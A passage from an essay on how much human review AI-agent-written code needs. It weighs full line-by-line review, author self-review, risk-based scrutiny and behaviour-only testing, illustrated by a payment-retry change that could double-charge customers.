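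### Whether people must read the code

Engineers disagree about how much of this a person still needs to do. The strictest view is that somebody must understand every line before it merges. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP that require a person to review every pull request. As described, the guidelines require review rather than complete understanding, but the reasons given for them, security and human responsibility, also support the stricter view, because an engineer who has not understood a change cannot knowingly vouch for it. Another reason, from Naur, is that a team that stops learning its own code loses the ability to change it. One interviewee did not want to automate reviews fully because reading them was the main way to find out what was happening in the product.

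The obvious objection is cost, which we can roughly estimate. Multiplying each developer's monthly pull requests by their median length at the company He and colleagues studied, and reading at the 150 lines an hour of Fagan's inspection meetings, gives:

```
early 2025:   21.2 × 35 ≈   740 lines    → about 5 hours a month
April 2026:   44.3 × 61 ≈ 2,700 lines    → about 18 hours a month
```

One reader would need these eighteen hours for each developer's output, which is a lot, but a team that cared enough could find the time. The true figure is probably much higher, because a few very large pull requests can contain most of the lines, and the median doesn't reflect their size. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to learn the surrounding code, which was most of the work in the payment example. A team that insists on full understanding can merge code only as fast as its engineers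 can learn it.

Newman and colleagues recommend that code authors do more of the work, including a round of AI review and corrections before asking a person to look. Asked to choose the two most helpful remedies, respondents most often picked self-review before submission (27 percent), followed by giving reviewers more context about the author's intent (26 percent). Reviewers could then concentrate on whether the change is a good idea and what might go wrong, and 71 percent said their reviewing had already shifted towards these higher-level concerns. The best argument for this approach is that the person who set the task knows its purpose and can collect evidence with less effort than a reviewer who starts from nothing. It also makes people who generate a lot of code do more of the checking.

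But intent and detail are not easy to separate. Retrying a timed-out payment is a sensible intention, and the double charge comes from one argument in a file the agent never edited. A reviewer who considered only the intention would approve the change, and the author could offer the agent's passing test as proof. The division works better if the reviewer names the risk and the author has to answer it. For example, the reviewer could ask, "What happens if the provider takes the money and the reply is lost?" The reviewer would not need to read the loop, but the author would have to produce a test for that case.

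Others think that scrutiny should depend on risk. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that someone working alone on a program that nobody uses yet needs a different approach from a team maintaining a decade-old one. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may merge without human review, and to track the code that people no longer look at. Nobody can read everything closely, so it makes sense to read the payment code closely and let a spelling correction through.

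But a team has to judge the risk of a change before anyone has understood it. A rule that sends every edit to the payment files to an experienced engineer would have caught the retry change. It would miss a one-line edit to a shared network setting that cut every timeout from 30 seconds to five, even though many more payments would then time out and need retries.

A team can test its rule by having someone carefully read a random sample of the changes it classed as low-risk. If the reader finds no harmful faults in 300 of these changes, the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 1 percent of all such changes contain one. This assumes the reader notices every harmful fault. If they notice only half, the limit is about 2 percent.

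The most radical view is that people should check what software does and leave the code unread. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code **must not** be reviewed by humans." They name OpenAI as another company that has built software with little or no human involvement. This view has some merit because customers experience only the software's behaviour, and people who read code miss many of its faults. Engineers already depend on large amounts of code they have never read, such as libraries and the machine instructions that compilers produce.

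The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks. A compiler translates a program whose meaning is precisely defined, and many other users have tested the same compiler. An agent works from a less precise request, such as "retry up to three times", and writes new code each time. A library is a closer comparison, but the shop's payment loop hasn't had the many users who find faults in a popular library.

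Some teams have merged unread code. One relied on repeated checks against a written specification to merge the 189-file change described earlier. The company described by He and colleagues also merged many changes without human review, and its revert rate stayed steady. But people at that company still read some code, and neither case shows what happens after several years, when engineers have to repair or extend a system that none of them has read.

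At the shop, checking behaviour alone would have worked if the tests had simulated a payment provider that loses replies, counted the charges and checked the reconciliation queue. The people most likely to think of these tests are those who know the payment system well. If they stopped reading the code, they would need another way to keep that knowledge, such as writing the tests themselves and investigating orders that go wrong.

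Whichever of these approaches a team takes, it can make its approvals more informative by recording what they are based on. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools separate claims generated by an AI from evidence that a person has validated. For a corrected version of the payment change, the reviewer could write:

```
Read:          the diff, payment_client.py and checkout.py
Ran:           payment test with two lost replies; provider recorded one charge
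Not checked:   how long the provider remembers an identifier
Responsible:   the engineer who requested the retries
```

A busy reviewer could fill this in as carelessly as they click "approve". But CI can confirm that the test ran, and the third line gives the responsible engineer a specific question to ask the payment provider before the release.
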